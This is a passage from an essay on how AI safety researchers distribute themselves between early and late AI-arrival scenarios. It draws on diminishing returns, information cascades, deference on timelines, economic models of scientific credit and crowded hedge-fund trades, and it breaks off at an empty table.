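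One more person can add much less than the average researcher does. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster and 500 would have had an 8% chance. The average contribution is 0.01 percentage points per person, but the second 500 add an average of only 0.004 points each. If returns are logarithmic, one more person would add about 0.003 points.

### People who have not arrived yet

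The number of people working on a scenario today can also be misleading, so Cotton-Barratt's formula counted future work too. *About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* makes a similar point about comparisons between causes, which often count only near-term resources.

Suppose the group of 20 people working on the late scenario grows by 20% a year, which is within Forethought's range for effective altruism's past growth. After ten years it would have about 124 people. One more person would then be worth about 0.0081, barely more than the 0.0079 in the early scenario, so the sixfold advantage would be gone. Some of the 380 people on the early scenario would presumably also switch once it was clear that AI was not arriving early. But someone who joins the 20 today could train many of the people who come later, and would then be worth more than any one of the 124.

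*Neglectedness should account for AI labour* counts the work AI systems will do when judging how neglected a problem is. On this view, a problem deserves priority now if it can't be left to them. It may have a deadline, as tests before a model's release do, or people may need the solution before they can safely use human-level AI. AI systems may be bad at the task, or people may not trust them with it. Nobody may assign them to it, because the subject is taboo or AI companies have nothing to gain. A technical puzzle that matters only in 2045 may therefore be less neglected than its small number of specialists suggests, while building trust between Chinese and American officials will probably still require people and take years.

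A scenario can also be neglected by the world but crowded within AI safety. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion. By that standard, everything in AI safety looks neglected. An accountant thinking of leaving a bank for AI safety should compare the good she would do in each, and she may easily do more good in AI safety, even working on the crowded early scenario. Once she has decided to move, she should compare the early scenario with the late one, and the world's neglect of both doesn't help her choose between them.

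People with other aims also do some of the work on a problem. 80,000 Hours suggests that most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research. If AI companies make their products more reliable because customers demand it, they may also help with scenarios in which dangerous AI resembles today's models. A count of safety researchers would then understate the effort going into those scenarios.

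### When a project needs a critical mass

Some projects achieve nothing until enough people have joined. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who wants to move a lump of hardened magma so that she can till her land. She can't lift it alone, but she and her wife can lift it together. The second person to arrive therefore adds the entire result, even though both are equally good workers. If the farmer assumed that every later worker would add as little as the first, she would never hire anyone.

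They think effective altruists make a similar mistake when they assume that the next dollar given to a charity will do about as much as the last one. That assumption holds for mosquito nets but not for changing a social norm. Footbinding lasted a thousand years because each family had reason to continue while the others did. It ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A campaign that persuaded slightly too few families would have looked like a complete failure.

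Suppose that useful work on the late scenario requires an institute of 50 people, and that only 20 have joined. A twenty-first would achieve nothing, so anyone deciding only where the next person should go will choose the early scenario. But the field as a whole should not leave the 20 where they are. It could move 30 people from the early scenario to complete the institute, for a loss of about 0.25 on the scale used above, or close the institute and send the 20 to the early scenario, for a gain of about 0.15. The institute should have its 50 people if its work would be worth more than 0.40, the sum of the two, and nobody if it would be worth less.

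Critical mass is therefore a reason to concentrate. A hundred people spread evenly over five such institutes would leave all five understaffed, and would do better to choose two. But critical mass is a poor reason for a 381st person to join the early scenario, which presumably passed any such threshold long ago. 80,000 Hours also thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area, and if so, they are mainly a reason to staff each institute properly.

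Thresholds matter less when nobody knows where they are. *Against neglectedness* describes problems where almost all the value comes from completing the final step. If that could happen after ten years of work or after ten thousand, every extra year has some chance of being decisive, and the expected returns may still be roughly logarithmic. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt described a case where returns are not logarithmic. If a task includes a routine part known to take 1,000 units of work, nobody can finish the task with 500, however lucky they are with the rest.

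### Work that helps in both scenarios

So far we have assumed that each person's work helps in only one scenario. But Greenblatt expects most work on early AI to carry over, and Forethought notes that such work builds a research community that could turn to other problems. If a tenth of each person's work on the early scenario is equally useful in the late one, the best split of the 400 people shifts from 300 early and 100 late to 333 and 67. If a fifth carries over, the best split is 375 and 25. If a quarter or more does, nobody should specialise in the late scenario.

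This is perhaps the best argument for a field that looks lopsided, but it assumes that work that carries over can replace the specialists' work, which is only partly true. A better test for deception in today's models may still be useful in 2040, but more tests like it won't produce a safety community in China or a politician with twenty years' experience. If the late scenario needs those, somebody has to work on them directly. Some work on the late scenario would also help in the early one, which would shift the best division back a little toward the late scenario.

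### Who should move

People also differ in what they can do. With 380 people on the early scenario and 20 on the late one, someone should still choose the early one if they would be more than about 6.3 times as productive there. A gap that large could exist. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and an expert on the inner workings of today's models might contribute very little to planning for 2045.

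But the choice of job should depend on who else could do it, as well as on which job a person does better. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Carlie and Dave, whose community needs one researcher and one person for outreach. A second person in either job would add nothing. Carlie would produce 2 units of value in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. Dave should do the research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach, because that split produces 8 units in total and the reverse produces 6.

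The same reasoning may apply to a researcher whose best work would be on the early scenario. If dozens of others can do that work nearly as well, and few can contribute to the late scenario, she should probably switch to the late one. *We can do better than argmax* recommends that some people work on the second- and third-ranked options even when everyone agrees on the ranking. Its reasons include diminishing returns, poor fit and a shortage of mentors. A newcomer who can't find a supervisor in the most important area may achieve less there than the formula suggests.

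### What someone would have to measure

The most useful thing to know would be how fast returns fall, since the best number of people for the early scenario was 300 with one plausible curve and 380 with another. One way to estimate this is to ask researchers what the field would have failed to achieve with half as many people. The commenter who corrected the 2022 career estimate used a question of this kind, and suggested crediting each doubling of total effort with a fixed reduction in risk, such as 5 to 10%. A student who later made a similar estimate used 5% and admitted that nobody had measured it.

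Carry-over would be easier to study. Researchers could take safety work from five years ago and check how much of it people still use. They could also ask organisations how many staff they had when they first produced something useful, which would give a rough idea of critical mass. Both answers would be based on the past, so they may not hold if the next change in AI is larger than the last.

Funders can run a more direct test, without knowing the shape of any curve, by comparing the weakest project they supported for the early scenario with the best one they rejected for the late scenario. If the rejected project would have done more good per dollar, given each scenario's probability and stakes, they should have moved some money to the late scenario. The test works only if funders receive proposals for the late scenario, and they may receive none if nearly everyone has already chosen the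 early one.

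## Why would people who share a goal still make the same choice?

People who all want the same outcome ought to be able to avoid crowding. Take the field of 400 researchers again, with an early scenario three times as important as the late one, so that the best division is 300 and 100. Suppose 350 of them work on the early scenario and 50 on the late one, and everybody knows this. One more person would do about 2.3 times as much good on the late scenario as on the early one, so somebody moves. The next person sees that the totals are now 349 and 51 and that another move would still help, so they move too. After fifty moves, the field reaches 300 and 100. Another move would do slightly more harm than good, so nobody else moves.

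The moves had to end because each one made the whole field more effective and there are only so many ways to divide 400 people. A more general result in game theory covers congestion games, in which an option's value depends on how many people choose it, as when drivers choose roads. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) applies Rosenthal's theorem that if people change their choices one at a time, each picking what is best given what the others are doing, they always reach a point where nobody gains by changing alone. That point can still be bad for drivers, since each cares only about her own journey. People with a shared goal avoid this problem as long as returns diminish and they aren't also competing for credit or prestige.

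The hundred people who all planned for AI within three years also shared a goal, but they chose without knowing what the others were choosing. The 400 took turns and always had an up-to-date count.

### When everyone moves at once

Suppose a widely read post reports that 350 people work on the early scenario and 50 on the late one, and 200 of the 350 switch in the same month. Each of them is right that one person's move would help, but together they leave 150 people on the early scenario and 250 on the late one. The old split did as much good as a well-divided field of 378 people, while the new one does only as much as a well-divided field of 299. Only the first 50 moves helped. Each later move did harm, and after about 115 moves the field was worse off than if nobody had switched.

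One more person would now do five times as much good on the early scenario. If the same 200 people all switch to it for that reason, they will be back where they started. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives an example of such a cycle in a game that always settles down when players take turns. Similarly, a couple who want to spend their evenings together may miss each other every night if each goes wherever the other went the night before.

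Computer scientists meet this problem when they share out jobs among machines. If every job goes to the machine that looked least busy in the last report, that machine is soon overloaded and stays so until the next report. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) calls this a herd effect. *How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher) found that it helps a great deal to pick two machines at random for each job and send the job to the less busy one. How much information to use depends on how old it is. In one case Dahlin describes, comparing 100 machines beat comparing two by more than 70% when the reports were almost live, but when they were very old, choosing one at random was twice as good as comparing two.

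Dahlin calculated what share of the jobs each machine should get before the next report, and then assigned jobs at random in those proportions. The 350 researchers could do something similar. If each of them switched with a probability of one in seven, about fifty would move, and the early scenario would nearly always end up with between 285 and 315 people. But they would have to know that the others were using the same rule, and few people would be willing to choose their career at random.

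Careers also respond much more slowly than computers. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes what can happen when demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. Wages rise at once because training new engineers takes years. The high wages lead more students to enrol, and about four years later they graduate into a glut. Wages then fall, enrolment drops, and another shortage follows. A student who starts a doctorate on slow scenarios because few people work on them now may likewise find, five years later, that many others had noticed the same gap.

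Students can avoid crowding into the same field if they think ahead. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that enrolment in engineering was remarkably sensitive to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted the American data reasonably well. Engineering students can look up wages, but a researcher choosing between scenarios has no comparable signal, and a list of who works where doesn't show which date each person is planning for.

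When people can't see how much work is going into each scenario, they can't correct an imbalance and have to guess what others will do. Arthur's *The El Farol Bar Problem* describes a bar in Santa Fe where people went to hear Irish music only if they expected few others to be there. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect an empty bar, they will all go. "Hardly anyone is preparing for AI within three years" is a similar forecast. It may be true when the first person acts on it, but it becomes less true each time somebody else does.

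### How a cascade starts

So far we have assumed that everybody knows how important each scenario is. In practice people have to estimate it, partly from other people's choices. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how this can go wrong with an example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. A hundred people arrive one after another, each with an equally reliable private hint about which is better. They can see where earlier arrivals went, but not the hints those people had.

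Ninety-nine of the hundred hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A happens to arrive first and goes to A. The second person can tell that the first had a hint for A. That hint cancels out her own hint for B, so she falls back on the 51% chance that A is better and goes there too. The second person would have gone to A whatever her hint was, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and he is in the same position as she was. All hundred end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

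Each of them chose sensibly, but by ignoring her hint, the second person kept useful evidence from the 98 people behind her. Banerjee calls this effect the herd externality. If the second person had followed her hint, the third would have gone to B, and so would everybody after him.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how often such a crowd goes wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late, and each person has private evidence that is right two times in three. People announce their answers in turn. The first person follows her own evidence. The second gives the same answer as the first if his own evidence agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.

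If the first two people both say "early", the third should say "early" too, even if his own evidence points to "late". Two answers of "early" have a probability of 5/9 if AI will come early and 2/9 if it won't, so they favour "early" by 5 to 2. His own evidence favours "late" by only 2 to 1. Everybody after him is in the same position and gives the same answer.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Each new pair therefore has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting none. Since the last case only repeats the process, the crowd settles on the wrong answer 2 times in 7, or about 29% of the time. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time. If p is the chance that one person's evidence is right, the chance that a long queue settles on the right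 answer is:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A longer queue hardly helps, because people who speak after a cascade has begun add no information, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 1,800. If 101 people with the same evidence had voted without hearing one another's answers, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. The order of arrival also matters. If the first two people both have evidence for "early", everyone says "early", but the same evidence in a different order can lead everyone to say "late".

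A respected expert can make this worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, explains that when an expert speaks first, the others all follow her at once even if her evidence is only slightly better than theirs. If she is right 68% of the time and each of the others is right 67% of the time, the whole crowd is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 29% without an expert. The survey notes that judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, as some US Navy courts still do.

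Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a thousand people have said "early", and someone publishes a finding for "late" that is only as reliable as one person's private evidence. The odds for "early" fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next person whose own evidence points to "late" will say so. If a field's view of timelines swings sharply after one modest result, the earlier consensus may have rested on very little evidence.

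Real people are more stubborn than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that players usually stuck to their own evidence when they would have earned more by following the others. On average they went against it only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, though other economists have disputed his test. This stubbornness costs the player money but helps those who come later. If all players behaved this way and knew that the others did, a cascade would begin only once one answer was three ahead, and would be wrong 1 time in 9 rather than 2 times in 7.

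Unlike the diners in the example, researchers lose something when others make the same choice, because returns diminish. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that this kind of loss can stop people from crowding onto one option. But it doesn't limit a cascade of beliefs, since a date doesn't become less accurate when more people believe it. Suppose all the evidence together would make the two scenarios equally important, but a cascade has convinced everyone that the early one is three times as important. Even if the 400 researchers choose in turn and always know the totals, 300 will end up on the early scenario and 100 on the other, instead of 200 on each. That loses the equivalent of 54 researchers, and no one could detect the loss from the headcounts alone.

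### Whose timelines are they?

An October 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suggested that this may have happened to AI forecasts, with people treating one another's timelines as independent estimates when all of them might go back to "the same (e.g.) ten people". If ten colleagues each have separate evidence that favours early AI by 2 to 1, their combined evidence favours it by 1,024 to 1, but if all ten got that evidence from the same person, the combined figure is still 2 to 1.

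One commenter remembered a case from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach some milestone. They believed it because clever people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a few of those people where they had heard it, and the claim traced back through others to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later the prediction came true. Deferring to Hassabis was sensible, since he was in a good position to know, but it would have been a mistake to treat the dozen people's views as independent.

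*Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey of 91 forum users about whom they defer to. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The write-up groups Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions, so someone who averaged the three would have learned less than it seemed.

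The survey is weak evidence about the field. Anyone could answer it, it is now four years old, and some respondents may have claimed independent views because that sounds better than admitting they borrowed them. But some of the people named less often probably defer to the famous ones, which would mean there are even fewer independent sources.

It can be hard to know whether you are deferring. Another commenter on the 2022 post described someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons. She thinks she is judging the reasons, but she may just be using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them. A third commenter warned of the opposite habit. If people in AI safety distrust a sceptic such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, they may take his doubts as a reason to expect AI even sooner.

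To avoid adding to a cascade, Greenblatt's reply to Ord gave probabilities close to the view he held before deferring to anyone. He was trying to report his own evidence rather than an answer that already included everyone else's. If everyone in the queue did this, later people could add up the evidence and would eventually be right. But readers need to know which kind of number he is giving. Deferring would make his range a little wider and his median later, though he thinks the difference is small, so someone who takes these probabilities for his final view will think he expects AI slightly sooner than he does.

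Some people in the field worry that shared AI tools have a similar effect. If most researchers ask the same two or three models for ideas, a bias in those models toward one theory or method could steer all those researchers toward it. This isn't strictly a cascade, because nobody has to see anyone else's choice, but it may be worse. If a hundred people all follow the same adviser, who is right two times in three, they will all be wrong together 33% of the time, compared with 29% for the queue. Nobody seems to have measured how much this narrows AI safety research.

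AI models can also influence which topics researchers choose, because they speed up some kinds of work much more than others. Researchers have good reason to take advantage of that, but if a model can do most of the work on a problem, that problem may need fewer people, and the work that models do badly may need more.

### When agreement is good evidence

People may also agree because they are right. In the 2022 podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, on AXRP, Wentworth, an independent researcher, said that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant were all working on basically the same problem, which was what abstraction is and where people's everyday concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because they had come from extremely different directions. He had started with problems in biology and economics, where he thought he had already met the main obstacles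 to aligning AI. He added that people's views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field.

If that is right, asking the three to spread out for the sake of variety would be a mistake, since two of them would have to leave the problem they all think matters most. Their agreement is also stronger evidence because there were many problems to choose from. With only two options, people often agree by chance. In Banerjee's full model there are infinitely many options, and if someone's private evidence points to exactly the option an earlier person chose, that option must be correct, because two mistaken people would almost never land on the same one. The inference is weaker for research problems, because some attract people by being elegant or suiting a mathematician's training, so several researchers could independently choose the same wrong one.

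Wentworth acknowledged that he had not developed his views completely independently. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, which Wentworth had followed for years and whose summer programme he had attended in 2019. But Wentworth noted that many others, including some MIRI employees, had followed MIRI just as closely without reaching similar views. This makes simple copying a less likely explanation. It also means that many people who knew the same arguments were not convinced.

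The convergence he describes could have more than one cause. Experience may lead people to the truth, but they also talk to one another over those years, and those who disagree may leave. Telling these explanations apart would require recording newcomers' views before they join, then following all of them, including those who quit. A study of only those who stayed could make it look as if experience produced agreement when the dissenters had left.

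A written record of what people thought before they met would also help with smaller groups. Another researcher came to AI safety from numerical computing and disliked MIRI's approach, but thought many of its classic arguments needed only minor repairs. Although this looks like independent support, even he could not have completely separated his own thinking from the influence of others in the field, because he began thinking about the subject in detail when he started working with them.

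Comparing people's reasons is often easier than comparing their histories. Suppose three people expect AI by 2028, one because of the trend in how long a task AI can complete, one because of spending on computer chips and one because of what she sees inside an AI company. If the task-length trend breaks, the other two still have their reasons. If all three rely on that trend, they will have to change their minds together. Reactions to a well-known forecaster's revised date also help show who was deferring. People with their own reasons will ask what new evidence there is, while people who were deferring will move their dates by about the same amount before seeing any.

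Wentworth was talking about three researchers, who could hardly crowd a problem. If 300 newcomers then chose the problem because those three agreed on it, they would add a lot of labour but no new evidence that it was the right one to work on.

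## What do models of science say about crowded research problems?

Scientists also divide themselves among problems without anyone directing them, and philosophers and economists have modelled how they do it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only model building would have succeeded, so they have not found the structure.

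Each of them chose the method that would be best for one person working alone, much as the hundred people who planned for AI within three years did. To find out what they should have done, Kitcher assumed that n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's promise, meaning its chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the two methods can work, the best number of people for the more promising one, out of N, is:

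n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, X-rays have a promise of 50% and models 30%, and k is 0.1, so ten people bring a method to about 63% of its full promise. The best division puts 53 chemists on X-rays and 47 on models, which gives a 79.5% chance of finding the structure. Putting all 100 on X-rays gives only a 50% chance, because the last fifty add almost nothing.

Suppose instead that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. A chemist's chance of winning is the chance that her method works divided by the number of people using it. If all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance, while the first to switch to models has a chance of nearly 3%. Chemists keep switching until nobody can gain by it, which leaves 63 on X-rays and 37 on models. Their chance of finding the structure is then 79.2%, almost as high as under the best division and higher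 than when chemists care only about the truth.

A forum post, *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, objects that a scientist who loves truth would also be drawn to a neglected method, because it has more left to teach. That seems right, and Kitcher allowed for such people. He called scientists altruistic if they would take up a method they thought inferior when the community needed someone to try it. His truth-seekers crowd onto the same method because they ignore what their colleagues are doing, and a scientist can take colleagues' choices into account without wanting a prize.

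Prize-seekers can get stuck too. If another method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody gains by being the first to switch, so all 100 may stay where they are. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this by moving their whole staff at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argued that this rule divides scientists efficiently among research programmes when a second success adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) replies that his argument assumes the first result is correct, and that the rule discourages people from checking it. This matters for AI safety because a second team that repeats a test for deception may find that the first team's model was not safe. Strevens (2013), in *Herding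 and the quest for credit*, later examined how the rule could fail to send scientists to the right problems.

### Why competitors crowd the best problems

Prize-seekers did much better than truth-seekers in the chemists' story, but they still put 63 people on X-rays when 53 would have been best. Economists have mostly studied this kind of overcrowding. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that competitors put too many people into the problems with the highest returns, even if whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society.

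We can see why by returning to the 400 researchers, with an early scenario three times as important as the late one. Instead of logarithmic returns, suppose that 50 people secure half of the good available in a scenario, 100 secure two-thirds and 150 secure three-quarters. Models of patent races often use a curve of this shape. Suppose also that the people working on a scenario share the credit for it equally.

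| | People, early | People, late | Credit per person, early | Credit per person, late | Value of one more, early | Value of one more, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 267 | 133 | 0.0095 | 0.0055 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Everyone seeks credit | 325 | 75 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 |

When researchers are divided between the scenarios in the way that does the most good, each person on the early scenario gets more credit than each person on the late one. Credit-seekers therefore move to the early scenario until credit per person is equal. At that point, one more person would do three times as much good on the late scenario as on the early one. Somebody who joins the early scenario receives 0.0080 in credit but adds only 0.0011, and the rest comes out of her colleagues' shares. The field now does only as much good as a well-divided field of about 367 researchers, a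 loss equivalent to 33 researchers.

This bias depends on how output grows with the number of people working on a problem. If output is proportional to that number raised to some fixed power, a newcomer takes the same fraction of her credit from colleagues whichever problem she joins, and credit-seekers divide themselves optimally among problems. The curve fitted to researchers in Québec had that form. But Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that output can't keep growing this way as more people join, because the chance of solving a problem can't rise above 100%. Once the most popular problem gets close to that limit, it attracts too many people.

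### Solving good problems too soon

Competing researchers also hurry. Hopenhayn and Squintani illustrate this with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In a given period, one researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. If there is only one period, society does equally well whether they split up or both work on the more valuable problem, since the expected value is 1.5 either way.

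With two periods, splitting up at first is better. The researchers can expect a total of 2.55 if they split up and then both work on the best problem left, compared with 2.50 if both start on the better one. Splitting up makes it more likely that the better problem is still open in the second period, when both can work on it. But if they are competing, both start on the better problem, because each expects to earn 1.25 by joining the other there and only 0.90 by taking the lesser one. A researcher who leaves a good problem for later gets only half the benefit of it still being open, and with hundreds of competitors she would get almost none.

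The losses grow when switching problems takes effort. Suppose learning a new problem takes each researcher effort worth 1, and the least valuable problem anyone works on is worth 2. A problem worth 10 then attracts eight people. When one of them solves it, all eight have to learn a new problem, which takes effort worth 8 in total and leaves a net gain of 2. A problem worth 5 attracts three people and also leaves 2. Economists call the extra value of a good opportunity over the poorest one worth taking "rent", and they call this result rent dissipation because the crowd's switching effort uses up all of that extra value. The field achieves no more than if every problem were only as valuable as the worst one anyone works on.

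In this version of the model, new problems keep arriving, and in the long run a crowded field solves the same ones as a well-divided field. The crowded field solves the good ones sooner but spends far more on moving researchers between problems. In a rough calculation using estimates of patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that competition achieved only 28% of the possible value. The figure is so low partly because a few patents are worth much more than the rest, and we can infer little from it about the size of the loss in AI safety. If researchers could move for free and never duplicated one another's work, there would be no loss, because they could all solve the best problem and then move to the next.

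A field could offset the bias by giving credit unfairly. Kleinberg and Oren (2011) showed in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* that a community can become more productive when some questions, or some researchers, get more credit than they deserve. In the example of the 400 researchers, work on the late scenario would need 73% more credit than it deserved to keep 133 people there. Favoring some researchers could also help, because if a famous researcher takes most of the credit for anything she helps with, lesser-known colleagues have reason to look for problems she isn't working on. However, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that in some cases no adjustment of this kind produces the best division of researchers among problems.

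### How competition narrows research in other ways

Researchers working on the same problem may also choose methods that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, studied two teams competing for a prize when society benefits only from the better result. Suppose both use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working, and they split the prize if both succeed. Each team's expected share of the prize is then 25%. If one team switched to an unrelated method with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one team succeeds would rise to 65%. But the switching team's expected share would fall to 22.5%, while its rival's would rise to 42.5%, so it stays with the common method. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics' projects are far too similar, and that academics are not "lone wolves" trying to be different from one another.

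Competitors may also prefer easy projects to valuable ones. A researcher who could build a simple test of today's models this month knows that somebody else will have built it by next year. A hard theoretical problem will probably still be unsolved then, so she builds the test first, even if the theory matters more. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, model this kind of race among firms and find that patents and prizes may fail to correct it. Choosing the right reward for a discovery requires knowing what people could have discovered instead, and a prize committee that sees the test doesn't see the theory its author gave up.

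Work on the late scenario may also be out of date before anyone needs it. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives the example of carmakers, who put almost all their research into petrol and diesel vehicles long after it was clear that alternatives would one day have a large market. In his simplest model, a scientist divides her time between a technology in use today and one that may replace it. She earns nothing from the replacement until people switch to it, and by then somebody else may have improved on her work and taken the reward.

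Suppose there is a 50% chance of the switch to the later technology and an 80% chance that somebody improves on a researcher's work before then. Each improvement adds 10% to quality, and her chance of success with a technology is the square root of the share of her time she spends on it. She will then spend less than 1% of her time on the later technology, although 11% would be best for society. The shares differ because society still benefits when others build on her work, but she does not.

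That conclusion relies on an assumption that may not hold in AI safety. In Acemoglu's example, nobody can make the later improvement unless the scientist has done the earlier work. That may be true of a safety community in China, but not of a technical puzzle that later researchers or AI systems could solve from scratch.

Acemoglu suggests a diverse group of researchers as a partial remedy. Some will work on the later technology because they are better suited to it, enjoy it, or are more confident that the switch is coming. Similarly, people who expect AI in 2045 will prepare for 2045 without anyone having to track how many people are working on each scenario. An organisation that hires only people with short timelines loses this protection against crowding, even if its timelines are the best available.

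A rush towards a big problem is not always a mistake. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, scientists decide whether to leave their ordinary work and compete to solve an important problem. Each scientist considers her chance of being first, but the benefit to society depends on how much sooner the solution arrives. Too many people join when the prestige is large and the benefit to society is small, and too few join when the reverse is true.

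They also show that publishing partial results can slow a field down. In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a disease jumped from songbirds to poultry. Once the first stage is published, Elton sees that he is unlikely to win the second, so he drops out and Daniela finishes alone. If they could publish only the complete answer, both would stay to the end and the answer would come about 5% sooner on average. The gain is small, and Elton would have to give up more of his other work.

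### Would people who want to help behave like this?

Most of these models assume that people want the reward for themselves. An AI safety researcher who also counts what her colleagues lose when she joins them would not have that reason to crowd. In the example of the 400 researchers, she would see that most of her credit on the early scenario came from other people's shares, so she would work on the late one.

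But people in AI safety also need jobs, citations and grants, and most probably care about both their careers and the outcome. Suppose all 400 give equal weight to their own credit and to the good done by the whole field. About 308 would still work on the early scenario, when 267 would be best, and the field would lose the equivalent of about 16 researchers instead of 33. Credit still influences each person's choice because it is usually much larger than the difference she makes to the total.

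The rewards in AI safety may encourage more crowding than the models predict. In the models, each person's share shrinks as others arrive, which eventually drives people away. But the average number of citations per author need not fall as a group grows. If each of 350 authors on the early scenario cites ten of the others, they receive ten citations each on average, the same as 50 authors on the late scenario who each cite ten of their own group. A salary doesn't shrink when a colleague joins either, at least until the money runs out. Someone who wants to be cited and employed may therefore have no reason to leave the crowd, and has a reason to join it if the larger group has more job openings.

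Credit also depends on who notices the work. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that when several people make the same discovery, those from marginalised groups can get less credit because of how the community is connected, even if they are equally skilled and nobody is biased against them. A researcher who works on an unpopular scenario far from the main AI safety offices may get less credit for a similar reason.

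The argument about solving good problems too soon applies less well to AI safety. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that an open problem will be worth just as much next year. If AI research may be fully automated by the end of 2027, a method for keeping control of the systems that do it could be worthless by the time it arrives in 2028, so there is little to gain by saving the problem for later. The argument applies better to problems that arise only in the late scenario, some of which can wait.

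These models show that credit could cause crowding, but they contain no data from AI safety, and nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect there. A study could compare researchers who have permanent posts or their own money with researchers on one-year grants who have similar skills and timelines. If credit matters, those with secure incomes should be spread more widely across the scenarios. If both groups are equally concentrated on the early scenario, the need for jobs and grants is probably not the main reason for the crowding.

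## How far do crowded trades in finance resemble crowded research?

A crowded trade is an investment position held by so many similar investors that its returns shrink and a rush to exit would cause losses. Crowding is easier to measure among investors than among researchers because there are records of prices, trading volumes and many investors' holdings.

### How a good trade becomes a crowded one

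Suppose a share is worth $100 but sells for $95. The first hedge fund (a private investment firm for institutions and the wealthy) to notice buys it and makes about 5% when the price recovers. Other funds notice too, and their buying pushes the price up to $99, so a manager who buys late can make only 1%. Her clients still expect 5%, so she borrows $4 for every $1 of her own and buys five times as many shares. Traders call this borrowing leverage, a different meaning from the leverage of a person's work.

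Borrowing multiplies losses too. If the price falls by 5%, the manager loses a quarter of her own money, and her lender may make a margin call, a demand for more security against the loan. If she can't meet it, she has to sell. Her sale lowers the price further and triggers margin calls at other funds that borrowed to buy the same share, so they sell as well. The company may not have changed, and its shares may still be worth $100.

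The manager would be safer if she knew how many other funds held the same position. In 2009 the economist Jeremy Stein pointed out that an investor who uses a common strategy usually can't know this. Someone who has worked out that a share is worth $100 knows to stop buying at $100, but many strategies don't set a price at which to stop. Momentum investors, for example, buy the shares that have risen most over the past year and sell those that have fallen most. When they see a price climb, they can't tell whether good news is still spreading or other momentum investors have already bought. Their own buying pushes the price higher, which makes the share more attractive to the next momentum investor.

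### What happened in August 2007

The best-documented case involves quantitative hedge funds, or "quants", which choose shares by computer. Many of them bought hundreds of shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of others, borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market rose or fell, gains on one set of shares should then roughly offset losses on the other.

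In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quant funds suffered huge losses. The press reported that they were down 5 to 30% for the month. Yet the American stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which were practically impossible under his firm's statistical models.

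The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The table shows the results for a fund that borrowed little and for one that borrowed about as much as Khandani and Lo thought such funds did.

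| August 2007 | $1 bought and $1 sold short per $1 of capital | $4 bought and $4 sold short per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
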